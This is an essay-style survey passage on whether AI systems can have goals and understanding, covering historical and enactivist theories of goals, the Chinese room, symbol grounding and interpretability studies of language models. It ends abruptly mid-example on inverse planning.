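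Training seems to be the right kind of process for giving states functions, though perhaps not under Millikan's strictest definition. But it gives functions to many states that aren't goals. The panda detector in AlexNet passes Dretske's test, for example, which is why Butlin added his requirement about learning from consequences. A history of selection can help settle what a state is for, but showing that the state is a goal requires something else.

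Training doesn't always settle what the state is for. Suppose the robot that goes after the salt cellar saw only white mugs in training, and no other white cylinders. Training could have selected for reaching mugs or for reaching white cylinders. For Millikan, the answer depends on which feature explains the past successes. The robot was rewarded when a person got something to drink from, so on her account its goal is a mug, and going after the salt cellar is a mistake. On Dretske's account the answer is less clear, because during training the same state indicated both mugs and white cylinders. If Millikan is right, the makers' purpose affects the robot's goal, because it determined what they rewarded. But if they had rewarded the wrong thing by accident, the goal would have depended on what they rewarded rather than what they intended.

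### A robot with no past

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and turning it, by pure chance, into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home and seems to greet his friends. A kitchen robot could come about in the same way, with every connection set as in the trained one. It too would steer round the table and fill the mug. Neither training nor evolution has shaped its states, so according to Millikan and Dretske they aren't for anything, and the duplicate at first has no goal.

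Many people find this absurd, but Millikan accepts it and defends it by comparison with other categories that depend on history. A perfect copy of a banknote, formed by chance, is not money even if every shop accepts it. A theory of what goals are in practice also need not cover this case, because it will almost certainly never arise. A network with only 100 connections, each with 256 possible settings, can be set up in 256¹⁰⁰ ways, a number with 241 digits, and real networks are vastly larger.

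An engineer who tests the stored description, for example by editing it, gets identical responses from the trained robot and its duplicate. The trained robot's history explains how it got its description, and may help to decide what counts as a mistake, but it plays no further part in moving the gripper. Nagel and others who define goal-directedness by a system's organisation treat it as a property that a system has here and now. Tugby (2024) explains in *The property of goal-directedness* that, on this view, a system that arose by accident could have a goal, and designers' intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

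The historical accounts also have the odd implication that the duplicate could gain a goal without any change in how it fetches water. If the robot keeps learning, Dretske could say that its states soon acquire functions, because their new successes help keep them connected to its movements. It seems better to say that the robot had a goal all along and that only the explanation of why it has that goal has changed.

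### Having to keep going

Hans Jonas thought that both selection and feedback leave out what makes a goal matter to the system that has it. A homing torpedo has a sensor and a rudder, as an animal has eyes and muscles, but the animal also has needs. Its body is constantly breaking down, and it survives only by taking in matter and rebuilding itself. It has something to lose because it would cease to exist if it stopped, whereas a machine still exists when it is switched off. Jaeger, who argued that algorithms are confined to small worlds, likewise holds that nothing can matter to a system that isn't alive.

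Enactivism, an approach to the mind that Francisco Varela and others developed, turns this into a theory. A living cell makes the molecules that form its membrane, and the membrane keeps those molecules together. The cell is also precarious, meaning it falls apart if these processes stop. This gives it a standard of success that no observer has to supply. Sugar is good for a bacterium because it helps keep these processes going, and poison is bad for it because it disrupts them.

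Barandiaran and Rama apply the idea to behaviour. They say that each repetition of a habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that make the next repetition likely. A single habit is more like a parasite than a person. But habits come to depend on one another, and a large enough network of them forms an identity that can grow stronger or fall apart. Goals belong to a system because of their place in such a network.

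Their main example is a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in a particular glass. The fridge and the pantry have none, so the guest tries a shop and then a café. If every way of getting the drink fails, the guest turns to a different means to some larger goal, such as feeling at home among friends. For Barandiaran and Rama, behaviour is directed at a goal only if the goal shapes how the behaviour starts, adjusts to obstacles and ends, including what the agent does after failing.

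Barandiaran and Rama test this theory on a well-known mistake that babies make at 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides it at B in full view, and after a few seconds the baby reaches for A again. They say the baby has the goal of getting the toy, but the habit of reaching for A conflicts with what the baby has just seen. Babies look toward the adult more after the failed search, which suggests they expected to find something. So the theory can identify a mistake without appealing to what evolution selected.

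A well-built robot could pass most of these tests of behaviour, since even a difference-engine is persistent and resourceful in Minsky's sense. Barandiaran and Rama reply that a robot may halt after finishing its task and still be "indifferent" to having succeeded, because success or failure has no effect on whether it continues to be what it is. They therefore exclude the robot because it lacks a web of self-sustaining habits, not because it fails the tests of behaviour.

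### Would a robot that repaired itself count?

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) gives the most detailed recent version of the view. On this view, a system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures that keep it going. A candle flame isn't autonomous, because it doesn't make or repair its wick. An autonomous system is goal-directed if it tends to stay in, or return to, conditions in which it can survive. To be an agent, it must also choose how to deal with its surroundings based on what might happen, using an inner organisation that it produces and revises itself. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because people chose what it measures, what it controls and what counts as success.

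López-Díaz and Gershenson propose ways to measure this. For one measure, they list the parts that turn a signal into a useful response, weight each by its importance to the system's survival, and calculate the share of the total weight that belongs to parts the system makes or maintains itself. Suppose the kitchen robot has three such parts: a camera system with weight 0.5, touch pads with weight 0.3 and a battery gauge with weight 0.2. If engineers make and maintain all three, the robot scores 0. If it learns to make and fit its own touch pads, it scores 0.3/(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.3. They say that no single measure is enough and that the set is still preliminary.

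Driving to a charger is a weak example of a goal that belongs to a robot, because a robot that runs flat can be recharged, whereas a mouse that runs out of food dies. But a machine could in principle have goals of its own. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that today's AI systems lack the required organisation, but they don't rule it out for all artificial systems. They use the word "neomachine" for a constructed system that partly produces its own means of sensing and control, and they suggest xenobots, small moving collectives built from living cells, as a test case. Barandiaran and Rama's theory may be easier for a robot to satisfy, because it depends on habits that maintain themselves rather than on a metabolism. A robot whose skills faded without use and supported one another might have the beginnings of a self-maintaining web of habits.

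Suppose a robot does make its own parts, and its owner gives it electricity only in return for errands. Fetching the mug helps the robot survive, so on the simplest version of the view, the mug is the robot's own goal. The next week the owner makes the electricity free. The robot keeps the same stored description and still fetches mugs in the same way, but the errands no longer help it survive. It would be strange if the goal had stopped being the robot's own.

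Human goals raise the same difficulty. Someone doing a crossword isn't trying to stay alive, and someone on a hunger strike is risking death for a cause. Barandiaran and Rama can explain many such cases because, in their account, a goal helps maintain a person's way of life and not just a body. The hunger striker, for example, is being faithful to an identity. But a parent who runs into a burning house to save a child may die, which would end all of the parent's habits. Even if the rescue expresses the parent's identity, expressing an identity is different from maintaining it, and a theory that treated them as the same could fit any goal.

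A more modest claim is that only a self-maintaining being can have goals, though its goals can be about anything. This fits the examples of the crossword and the burning house, but it needs further argument. If a goal can have nothing to do with survival, it isn't obvious why only something that has to survive could have it. The enactivists explain well why some goals matter to a system, but they have not shown that a system must have something at stake before its behaviour can have a goal.

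### Whose good?

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, also argues that accounts of goals leave out value, but he starts from the marble in the bowl. Defenders of feedback theories had tried to exclude the marble for being too simple, so Bedau imagines more complicated devices: a pendulum hung from a rubber band, so that its length changes with the temperature; a pendulum with a magnet beneath its steel bob, so that two forces pull it back; and linked pendulums whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. These devices have independent variables and very indirect causes, but none of them is trying to hang straight.

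Bedau imagines an animal with a marble in a bowl-shaped organ that helps it keep its balance. The marble moves exactly as an ordinary marble in a bowl would, but its behaviour has a purpose because it is good for the animal. Bedau concludes that at least part of what the ordinary marble lacked was value for someone or something. By "good for" he means that the beneficiary has interests of its own, whatever anyone else thinks of it. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool needs water to continue.

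On this view, the kitchen robot's behaviour can be goal-directed because it benefits the person who gets the water, much as a steam engine's governor benefits the people who use the engine. But the benefit goes to the person rather than the robot, which is close to what Searle said about tools.

A reductionist's best answer is that Bedau tried adding the wrong things. None of his pendulums is a difference-engine with a stored description of hanging straight. A marble that is useful to an animal has gained a function, but like a stag's antlers, it still has no goal. Behaviour can also have a goal without benefiting anyone, as when the robot opens cupboards to get at the salt cellar.

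Even if goals require value, a reductive account of them could still be correct. Bedau himself allows that people may be able to discover whether a plant is flourishing by studying it. If being good for a plant consists in helping it grow and repair itself, a biologist could explain that in terms of cells that have no interests.

### The cat at the mousehole

Tugby objects to reductive accounts in general. His main example, from Israel Scheffler, is a cat crouching at a mousehole from which no mouse comes. Since nothing happens, a reductionist who relies on behaviour has to appeal to what *would* happen. The obvious suggestion is that the cat is after a mouse if it would catch one that appeared.

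But suppose the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. Then the cat wouldn't catch the mouse, although it is waiting for one now. The reductionist can add the condition that the cat's state of mind stays the same long enough. Other things can still interfere, though. A hawk may be trying to kill its prey even if strange shadows always make it miss. Adding "unless something interferes" makes the claim trivial, because it then means that the animal would reach its goal unless it didn't. An animal can also pass the test without having the goal. The cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it isn't crouching at the hole for cream.

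Philosophers met the same problems when they tried to define fragility by what would happen if someone struck the object. Tugby suggests that fragility is a real power of a glass, and that this power explains why the glass would break. Similarly, he suggests that a goal-directed system has powers directed toward an outcome, even if it never happens, and that these powers explain what the system would do. He doesn't claim to have proved that no reductive definition can work, and he admits that his view may have trouble with goals that are impossible to achieve.

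One reply is to consider many possible situations instead of one. The owner with the salmon appears in only a few of them, so the cat would still catch the mouse in most. This helps with the salmon case but not the cream case, because the cat would also go after cream in most situations where there was some.

A stored description deals with both problems. If the cat's brain contains a state that stands for a mouse, and that state keeps it crouching at the hole, then the cat is waiting for a mouse, however it would respond to salmon or cream. Tugby mentions this option but objects that simple goal-directed systems don't seem to have representations. This is a problem for anyone who wants one theory to cover thermostats, kidneys and cats, but less so for someone who says that a thermostat has a goal only in a thin sense, or has none. The reductionist still has to explain what makes a brain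 state stand for a mouse, and the historical accounts are attempts to explain this.

Tugby's examples also count more strongly against definitions than against explanations. Nobody has a perfect definition of fragility, but engineers can explain why glass breaks by describing its atomic bonds and how cracks spread through it. They don't need to list everything that might stop a glass from breaking. Similarly, someone could explain how a robot's memory, camera and motors give it a goal without a formula that covers every possible interruption. Tugby allows that a system's powers may depend on the powers of its parts, though he denies that this reduces the system's powers to those of the parts. If the parts' powers are already directed toward ends, as some of his allies think, the explanation never reaches parts that wholly lack direction. But a motor's power to turn isn't directed toward mugs,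 and the reductionist set out to explain how the whole robot comes to be directed toward them.

Tugby thinks that both machines and organisms can have powers of this kind. If the robot has one, its goal depends on what the robot itself can do, so accepting his view wouldn't mean that the goal belongs to the engineers.

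## What understanding adds to processing

A robot could have a goal of its own without understanding anything about mugs or water. Searle thought no program, however good, would be enough to give it that understanding. He aimed his best-known argument at programs whose makers hoped to explain how people understand stories.

### Finding the goals in a story

The computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson set out the theory behind these programs in *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977). In one of their group's stories, a hungry woman called Willa picks up a Michelin guide and gets into her car. Readers see at once that she is going to a restaurant, though the story doesn't mention one. Robert Wilensky's program PAM filled the gap in roughly this way:

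1. A hungry person usually has the goal of eating.
2. One plan for eating is to go to a restaurant.
3. That plan requires finding out where a restaurant is and getting there.
4. Reading the guide does the first of these, and driving does the second.

PAM explained an event by finding a goal that the event served. The kitchen robot works the other way, from a goal to actions, but both need information about which actions serve which goals.

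For routine events, Schank and Abelson used scripts, which are stored sequences such as entering a restaurant, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. Suppose that in a story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying. Most people would say he didn't eat it, although that detail isn't in the story. A program with a restaurant script can give the same answer, because the man's exit doesn't fit the usual ending.

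Someone had to write every script and plan, so the programs could handle only a few kinds of story. Searle's objection would apply even if they had covered every story.

### The Chinese room

In his 1980 paper, Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions about it, all in Chinese. He uses the rule book to choose which symbols to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He is doing what Schank's programs do, but he doesn't understand the story.

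He later set out the argument in steps:

1. A program consists of formal rules, which deal with the shapes of symbols and ignore their meanings.
2. Minds have contents, since thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols by their shapes is not enough, by itself, to give them content.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough, by itself, to produce a mind.

The room is supposed to establish the third premise, because the man has everything a program could give him and still understands nothing. Searle accepted that machines can think, because he considered the brain a thinking machine, but he thought the brain owed this ability to its causal powers and not to its program.

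Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked the third premise in 1990 with a parallel case. Someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no glow, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does make waves, but their frequency is far too low to be visible. The man in the Chinese room may be making a similar mistake because he works so slowly. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word. At one operation a second, the man would need more than 6,000 years to produce the first one. Searle replied that waves cause light through their physical properties, whereas the shapes of symbols have no such power to cause meaning. The comparison doesn't prove Searle wrong, but it makes the man's impression of what is going on in the room look like poor evidence.

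### Two replies

According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rule book and boxes does. The man is only one part, doing the job of a processor. A reductive explanation of understanding should lead us to expect that one part can lack the understanding that the whole system has.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Jack Copeland and others have objected that this doesn't show that the system lacks understanding. Suppose someone memorises a chess program's coded rules without knowing that they have anything to do with chess. He could beat strong players by post and truthfully say that he doesn't know how to play, even though a process inside him produces good chess moves. In the same way, a system inside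 the man might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. This objection shows a gap in Searle's argument, but it gives no reason to think that the system does understand.

The robot reply puts the program in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols have causal connections with the things they stand for. The first of Searle's two answers is that anyone who makes this reply accepts his main point, that a program alone isn't enough for understanding. That is true, but it does little to weaken reductionism, because an explanation of the kitchen robot can include its camera, gripper and training.

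Searle's second answer is to put the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. The man is again only part of the system, so this answer works only if Searle has already defeated the systems reply. Jerry Fodor also pointed out in 1980 that the causal connections have to be the *right* ones, and that a man shuffling symbols between a camera and an arm might not provide them.

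### Symbols that connect to things

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them. He compared a pure symbol system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more entries, so the learner never learns what the words refer to.

Harnad proposed that basic symbols must get their meaning directly from the senses, while other symbols can get theirs from descriptions that use the basic ones. For example, a system first learns to recognise horses and stripes by their distinguishing visual features, and gives each category a name. It can then learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes", and recognise the first one it sees.

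Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a language model trained only on text lacks a connection between words and the things they refer to. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages it carries. When an islander asks how to use some sticks to fight off a bear, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. Current models can give sensible advice in such cases, contrary to what the example predicts. But Bender and Koller were also making a claim about meaning, and good advice doesn't settle whether the model's words are about bears.

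Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report an argument by Mollo and Millière that a model's internal states can represent things in the world, because a history of selection gives a state its function. If training has given a state the function of representing bears, then activating it for something else is an error. But a model trained only to predict text succeeded by matching words, so the state's function might be to track the word "bear". Later training that rewards true or helpful answers makes it more plausible that the state represents bears themselves.

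Harnad has continued to deny that text-only models are grounded. The kitchen robot is easier to count as grounded. If it learned to connect the word "mug" with camera images and successful grasps, it comes close to meeting his original requirement.

### Three accounts and a lookup table

Grounding would explain how the robot's words are about the kitchen, but the word "mug" might also be grounded for a parrot that says it only when it sees a mug. Philosophers who write about understanding usually require more than grounding, and many think understanding consists in seeing connections.

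A good test for their accounts is a lookup table, which stores the answer to every question and calculates nothing. Suppose a table has a million entries, one for the product of each pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. Does it understand multiplication?

Alison Hills and Henk de Regt associate understanding with the ability to deal with new situations and say what would happen if things were different. The table fails on 1,000 × 2, which is outside its range, but it answers every question within that range. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length, which would pass any test of that length. If understanding is only the ability to give the right answers, Block's machine has it. Most people find this unacceptable, so they also require the system to produce its answers in the right way.

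In their accounts of understanding, Jonathan Kvanvig and Stephen Grimm emphasise grasping how things depend on one another. We can test for this by changing one fact. If someone edits a multiplication table so that 6 × 7 is 43, the table will still give 112 for 16 × 7. A child who believed that 6 × 7 was 43 and used long multiplication would get 113. This mistake shows that the child connects the two products, which the table doesn't do.

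According to Daniel Wilkenfeld, understanding involves a compact representation that its owner can manipulate. Long multiplication, for example, needs only the 100 products of single digits and a rule for combining them, and it works for numbers of any length. Compactness alone isn't enough, because a compressed file of a multiplication table would take up less space than the table but be no use until someone unpacked it.

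The kitchen robot could pass or fail each of these tests, depending on how it works. With 20 objects that can each be in 10 places, a table of what to do in every arrangement would need 10²⁰ rows. A robot that stores where each object is, along with general information about which things block or support others, can work out what to do in an arrangement it hasn't encountered before. If someone tells it that the cereal box is full of stones, it should reconsider its plan to push the box aside but keep its information about the tap unchanged.

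Lookup tables can also be hard to trust. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, points out that if we know nothing about where a table's entries came from, 120 correct answers are no evidence that its other answers are right. He thinks large neural networks are no better, because nobody can have a manageable theory of how billions of connections produce an answer. But researchers who look inside networks have had some success in building such theories, at least for particular tasks.

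### Three tiers in language models

Beckmann and Queloz use this research to distinguish three kinds of understanding in language models.

Conceptual understanding connects the many ways one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. It reaches its highest levels only for that bridge, so it isn't a general pattern for bridges or landmarks. The pattern also affects what the model writes. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

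The second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, connects concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. Intervention experiments suggest that certain layers of the network add such facts once the pattern for the subject is active. This tier also includes tracking a situation as it changes.

Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with a rule. For example, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network to add two numbers and subtract 113 if the sum was 113 or more, so that 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. At first the network memorised its training examples and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new ones rose to nearly 100 per cent.

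The researchers found that the network turns each number into an angle, with 113 making a full circle, so 55 becomes about 175 degrees and 71 about 226. Together they make 401 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41 degrees, the angle for 13. Because 13 is hard to distinguish from 12 or 14 on one circle, the network repeats this on circles that turn at five different speeds and combines the results. It learned this method only when training penalised large connection weights, and so penalised keeping a memorised table.

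This network passes Wilkenfeld's test about as clearly as anything could. Searle could still object that rotating angles is one more way of handling symbols by their shapes. But the evidence counts strongly against the separate claim that networks trained on examples can only look up and recombine those examples.

### Many mechanisms at once

Large models rarely use one neat method for a task. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism that estimates the sum at around 92, another that determines that it ends in 95, and a third that determines that the last digit is 5. Combining these results gives 95. When the model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway favours sports in general and another favours basketball in particular.

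Beckmann and Queloz call this a motley mix because good mechanisms run in parallel with memorised text and crude shortcuts, and the shortcuts sometimes determine the output. Researchers found a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms can override it when the premises are implausible. The model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one of the same form about apples being fruits.

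People use shortcuts too, and find it harder to accept valid arguments when the premises are silly. Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain a lot. They conclude that a model's good performance gives less reason to trust it than a person's would. This also suggests that "does the model understand?" is too broad, since the answer may differ between tasks, or between two arguments of the same form.

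They also distinguish a rule learned in training from one worked out on the spot. They illustrate the second with the ARC puzzles, in which a solver must infer from a few example pairs the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They say language models typically do worse on these than people, but models have improved very quickly. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 per cent on the original set, and 87.5 per cent with more computation. A newer set, ARC-AGI-3, has interactive puzzles without instructions, so the solver also has to work out the goal.

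### A network that keeps track of a board

The best-known evidence that a network can follow a changing situation comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and each move flips every line of the opponent's discs that it traps. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds which square.

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model was not given a board or the rules, yet it learned to produce legal moves. The researchers left out of the training data every game that began with a particular opening, a quarter of all possible games, and the model still produced legal moves in those games.

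To test whether the network was tracking the board, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered the contents of the squares with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. A powerful probe might compute the board state rather than read it from the network, so the researchers also altered the activity that seemed to represent a disc, to change the disc from black to white. The network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one.

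Simple probes had failed at first, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Later the same year, Nanda and colleagues looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", and a simple probe could then read every square almost perfectly. The network represented pieces by whether they belonged to the player about to move, much as Pengi represented the bee chasing the penguin. In 2025, Yuan and Søgaard found similar board representations in larger, newer models.

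Other results count less in the network's favour. Nanda's group found that the network seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of the game, when cruder rules may be good enough. In 2024 Lin and colleagues found that it used many narrow rules, such as one that updates certain squares only after a particular move with particular neighbours.

### A map with impossible streets

A network's legal moves are weak evidence that it has a good model of its world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random has no model of the board, but if the columns are 1,000 discs high, it will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

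They proposed two better tests of whether a network has a proper map of a city. The first checks that it allows the same continuations after two routes that end at the same corner with the same destination ahead. The second checks that, after two routes that end in different situations, it allows different continuations wherever the streets differ.

They used taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each network received a starting point and a destination, and learned to predict the turns. One trained on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes under varying street conditions, and the third on random routes. In the table, a true map would score 1 on both tests. In the last column, each turn had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability.

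| Training routes | Same situation | Different situations | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 6% |
| Shortest, varied conditions | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 4% |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

All three networks looked excellent by the older measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and probes could recover the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time. The first network found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys. But when the researchers drew the map implied by the routes of the third and best network, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors alone couldn't explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan.

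On the accounts above, the first two networks have little understanding of the city. They can't answer what-if questions about detours, and they don't connect different ways of reaching the same place. The theorem about world models doesn't rule them out, because it applies to agents that succeed at many kinds of goal, and these networks had only learned to continue ordinary journeys. Training on random routes, which include many strange situations, helped a lot.

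Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on computer-generated games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly and failed immediately when forced to make moves it would not usually choose. Beckmann and Queloz report that squares far from a move affected whether the championship network chose it, and they compare this with an expert's sense of the whole board. Given the network's poor test results, the effect could equally be a sign that irrelevant squares were interfering.

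They also tested general language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers for the two sets about which further clues were allowed, scoring 0.21 out of 1.

### Right definitions and wrong examples

Exams can test people's understanding because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it that way and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a model could go wrong in ways no person would, and so pass the exam without having the concept. They call this potemkin understanding, after the legend of Potemkin's fake villages.

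"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports a test in which seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to sort examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still made errors about 28 per cent of the time when sorting and 40 per cent of the time when writing or editing. (The published figure for sorting is 0.55 because the error rate was doubled so that guessing would score 1.) GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

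In another experiment, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later classified what it had written. GPT-4o's two answers were inconsistent about 32 per cent of the time, and those of the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2 per cent of the time.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't use, and that the experiment had no human comparison group. This lack matters most for the writing task, since many people can define a sonnet but couldn't write one. It matters less for the rhyme, because GPT-4o could recognise its failure, and people who can do that can easily think of a rhyming word. The essay also halves the error rates for writing and editing, although those rates had not been doubled. Even so, its author doubts that people would do as badly as the models.

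### Whether newer models still fail

Most of these models are now old, but recent studies have found related gaps. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) uses, among other tests, short stories in which a character lacks some piece of information, such as a shopper who picks up a can of crisps without knowing that the crisps are mouldy. A Llama model correctly identified what characters knew or believed 99.4 per cent of the time, but was right only 27.5 per cent of the time when it had to apply this, for instance to predict whether the shopper would pay. Schank and Abelson's programs were designed to make this kind of inference. Extra help in the prompt or further training closed part of the gap, so some of the ability was present but unused.

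*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable answers. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 93 to 96 per cent of cases correctly on one simple set of problems, but their lists scored 26 and 8 percentage points lower, respectively. Both models also had a large gap on computer code. Switching reasoning on closed the gap for problems where the model could carry out a rule.

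Reasoning doesn't always help. *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the full code for a database's rules and asked which states of the database were legal. With high reasoning effort, the model rejected every illegal state, but it also rejected all 50 legal ones. In a version where it could run its own checks, it misread a convention about how records start out. If a similar misreading caused the original failure, that failure is nearly the opposite of potemkin understanding, because a person who had misread one rule would also make the same mistake every time.

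*KLEAR* (2026) tested eight models on questions in Korean that required the same knowledge but were increasingly demanding in how it had to be used. Even when the models were given the relevant facts, their accuracy on the hardest questions ranged from 62.7 to 94.3 per cent. Telling them how to apply the facts raised accuracy by another 2.9 to 15.3 percentage points. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) similarly finds that leading models can misapply rules with nested exceptions while giving fluent, legal-sounding reasons.

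Newer models still sometimes fail to apply a rule they can state. The gap seems to be smaller in the strongest models and often shrinks when they have time to work through a problem, so it looks more like a matter of degree than a permanent limit. But none of these studies repeats the original test of definitions, so they can't show how much the gap on that test has changed.

### What the kitchen robot would need

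For a robot asked to bring water, the accounts imply different requirements:

| Account | What understanding the kitchen would require |
|---|---|
| Schank and Abelson | explaining events by goals, such as that someone left a mug by the kettle to make tea and may still want it |
| Harnad | connecting "mug" and "water" to things it can see and handle |
| What-if questions | acting sensibly if the tap is off or the mug has no handle |
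| Grasp of dependence | changing the right beliefs, and only those, when it learns that the mug leaks |
| Compact representation | using a few general facts about containers for mugs, jugs and pans alike |
| Searle | having causal powers like those of a brain |

A single robot could meet the first five requirements, and an experimenter could test for most of them. But Searle doesn't say which powers the sixth requires or how to check for them. He later argued that a state can be about something in its own right only if it could in principle become conscious. Harnad thinks that a fully grounded robot might lack the feeling of understanding, and that without that feeling there would be no real meaning.

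In people, the feeling of understanding is not a reliable guide to whether they understand. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked volunteers to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The volunteers lowered their ratings after trying to explain how the devices worked. They had mistakenly felt that they understood, so the feeling isn't enough for understanding, though it could still be necessary.

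Some people with damage to the visual areas of the brain have blindsight, which lets them respond to things they say they can't see. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man who walked down a cluttered corridor without hitting anything, though he wasn't aware of seeing the obstacles. He did part of what the kitchen robot does, apparently without visual experience. But philosophers have noted that a thirsty person with blindsight doesn't reach for a glass of water in the blind part of their visual field.

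This case doesn't show that using a scene for one's own purposes requires consciousness. As Ned Block pointed out in 1995 about such cases, the patient has no experience of the glass, but information about it also doesn't reach the parts of the brain that plan and decide. The second lack is enough to explain why the patient stays thirsty. A robot's camera can give its planner everything it needs to find the water, and whether the robot also experiences seeing the glass would make no difference to any of the first five tests.

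## Attributing goals from behaviour and internal states

We can explain why a thirsty person walks to the tap without knowing what they feel or how their brain works. We treat them as having beliefs and goals, and expect them to act sensibly on them. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and we can take it towards any system whose behaviour we want to predict. We could also predict the kitchen robot's behaviour from the masses and voltages of its parts, which Dennett calls the physical stance, or from what its designers built the parts to do, which he calls the design stance. We can use the design stance to predict that a light will come on when the battery is low. But if someone has just moved a chair into the robot's path, the easiest way to predict what the robot will do is to assume that it wants the mug and has noticed the chair.

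Dennett (1981), in *True believers*, imagines a Martian who predicts events on Earth by calculating the path of every particle. A woman's husband tells her on the phone that he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A person who overhears her predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but can't understand how the person did so without an enormous calculation. If one road is closed, the husband will take another. In a passage that *The intentional stance* quotes, Dennett writes that such patterns "impose themselves, not quite inexorably but with great vigor".

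In *True Believers*, Dennett holds that belief is objective but that only someone using the intentional stance can detect it. He meant this as a position between two views. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about what is inside a person, which others can often guess. On the second, it is more like having style or talent, which depends partly on who is judging.

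In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", he explained how that could be so. A pattern in some data is real if it allows a shorter description than a complete record. Suppose the robot comes to the same fork 1,000 times, with a mug on the left or the right at random. A complete record of its turns takes 1,000 bits. If the robot goes to the mug's side 80 per cent of the time, someone who knows where the mug was each time can use a code that is short for the usual turns and longer for the exceptions. This cuts the record to about 722 bits. The pattern is real although it fails one time in five, and the saving does not depend on what anyone thinks about robots.

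### Working backwards from actions

In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum turned the intentional stance into a calculation called inverse planning. An ordinary planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts with what someone did and works out the goal:

1. List the possible goals, and say how likely each one is before anything happens.
2. For each goal, work out how likely a fairly sensible planner would be to take each observed action.
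3. Multiply these probabilities together, and then by the goal's starting probability.
4. Divide each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.

Suppose the kitchen has a mug on the left and a glass on the right, and the robot's goal is equally likely to be either one. Assume the robot moves toward its goal 80 per cent of the time and away from it 20 per cent.

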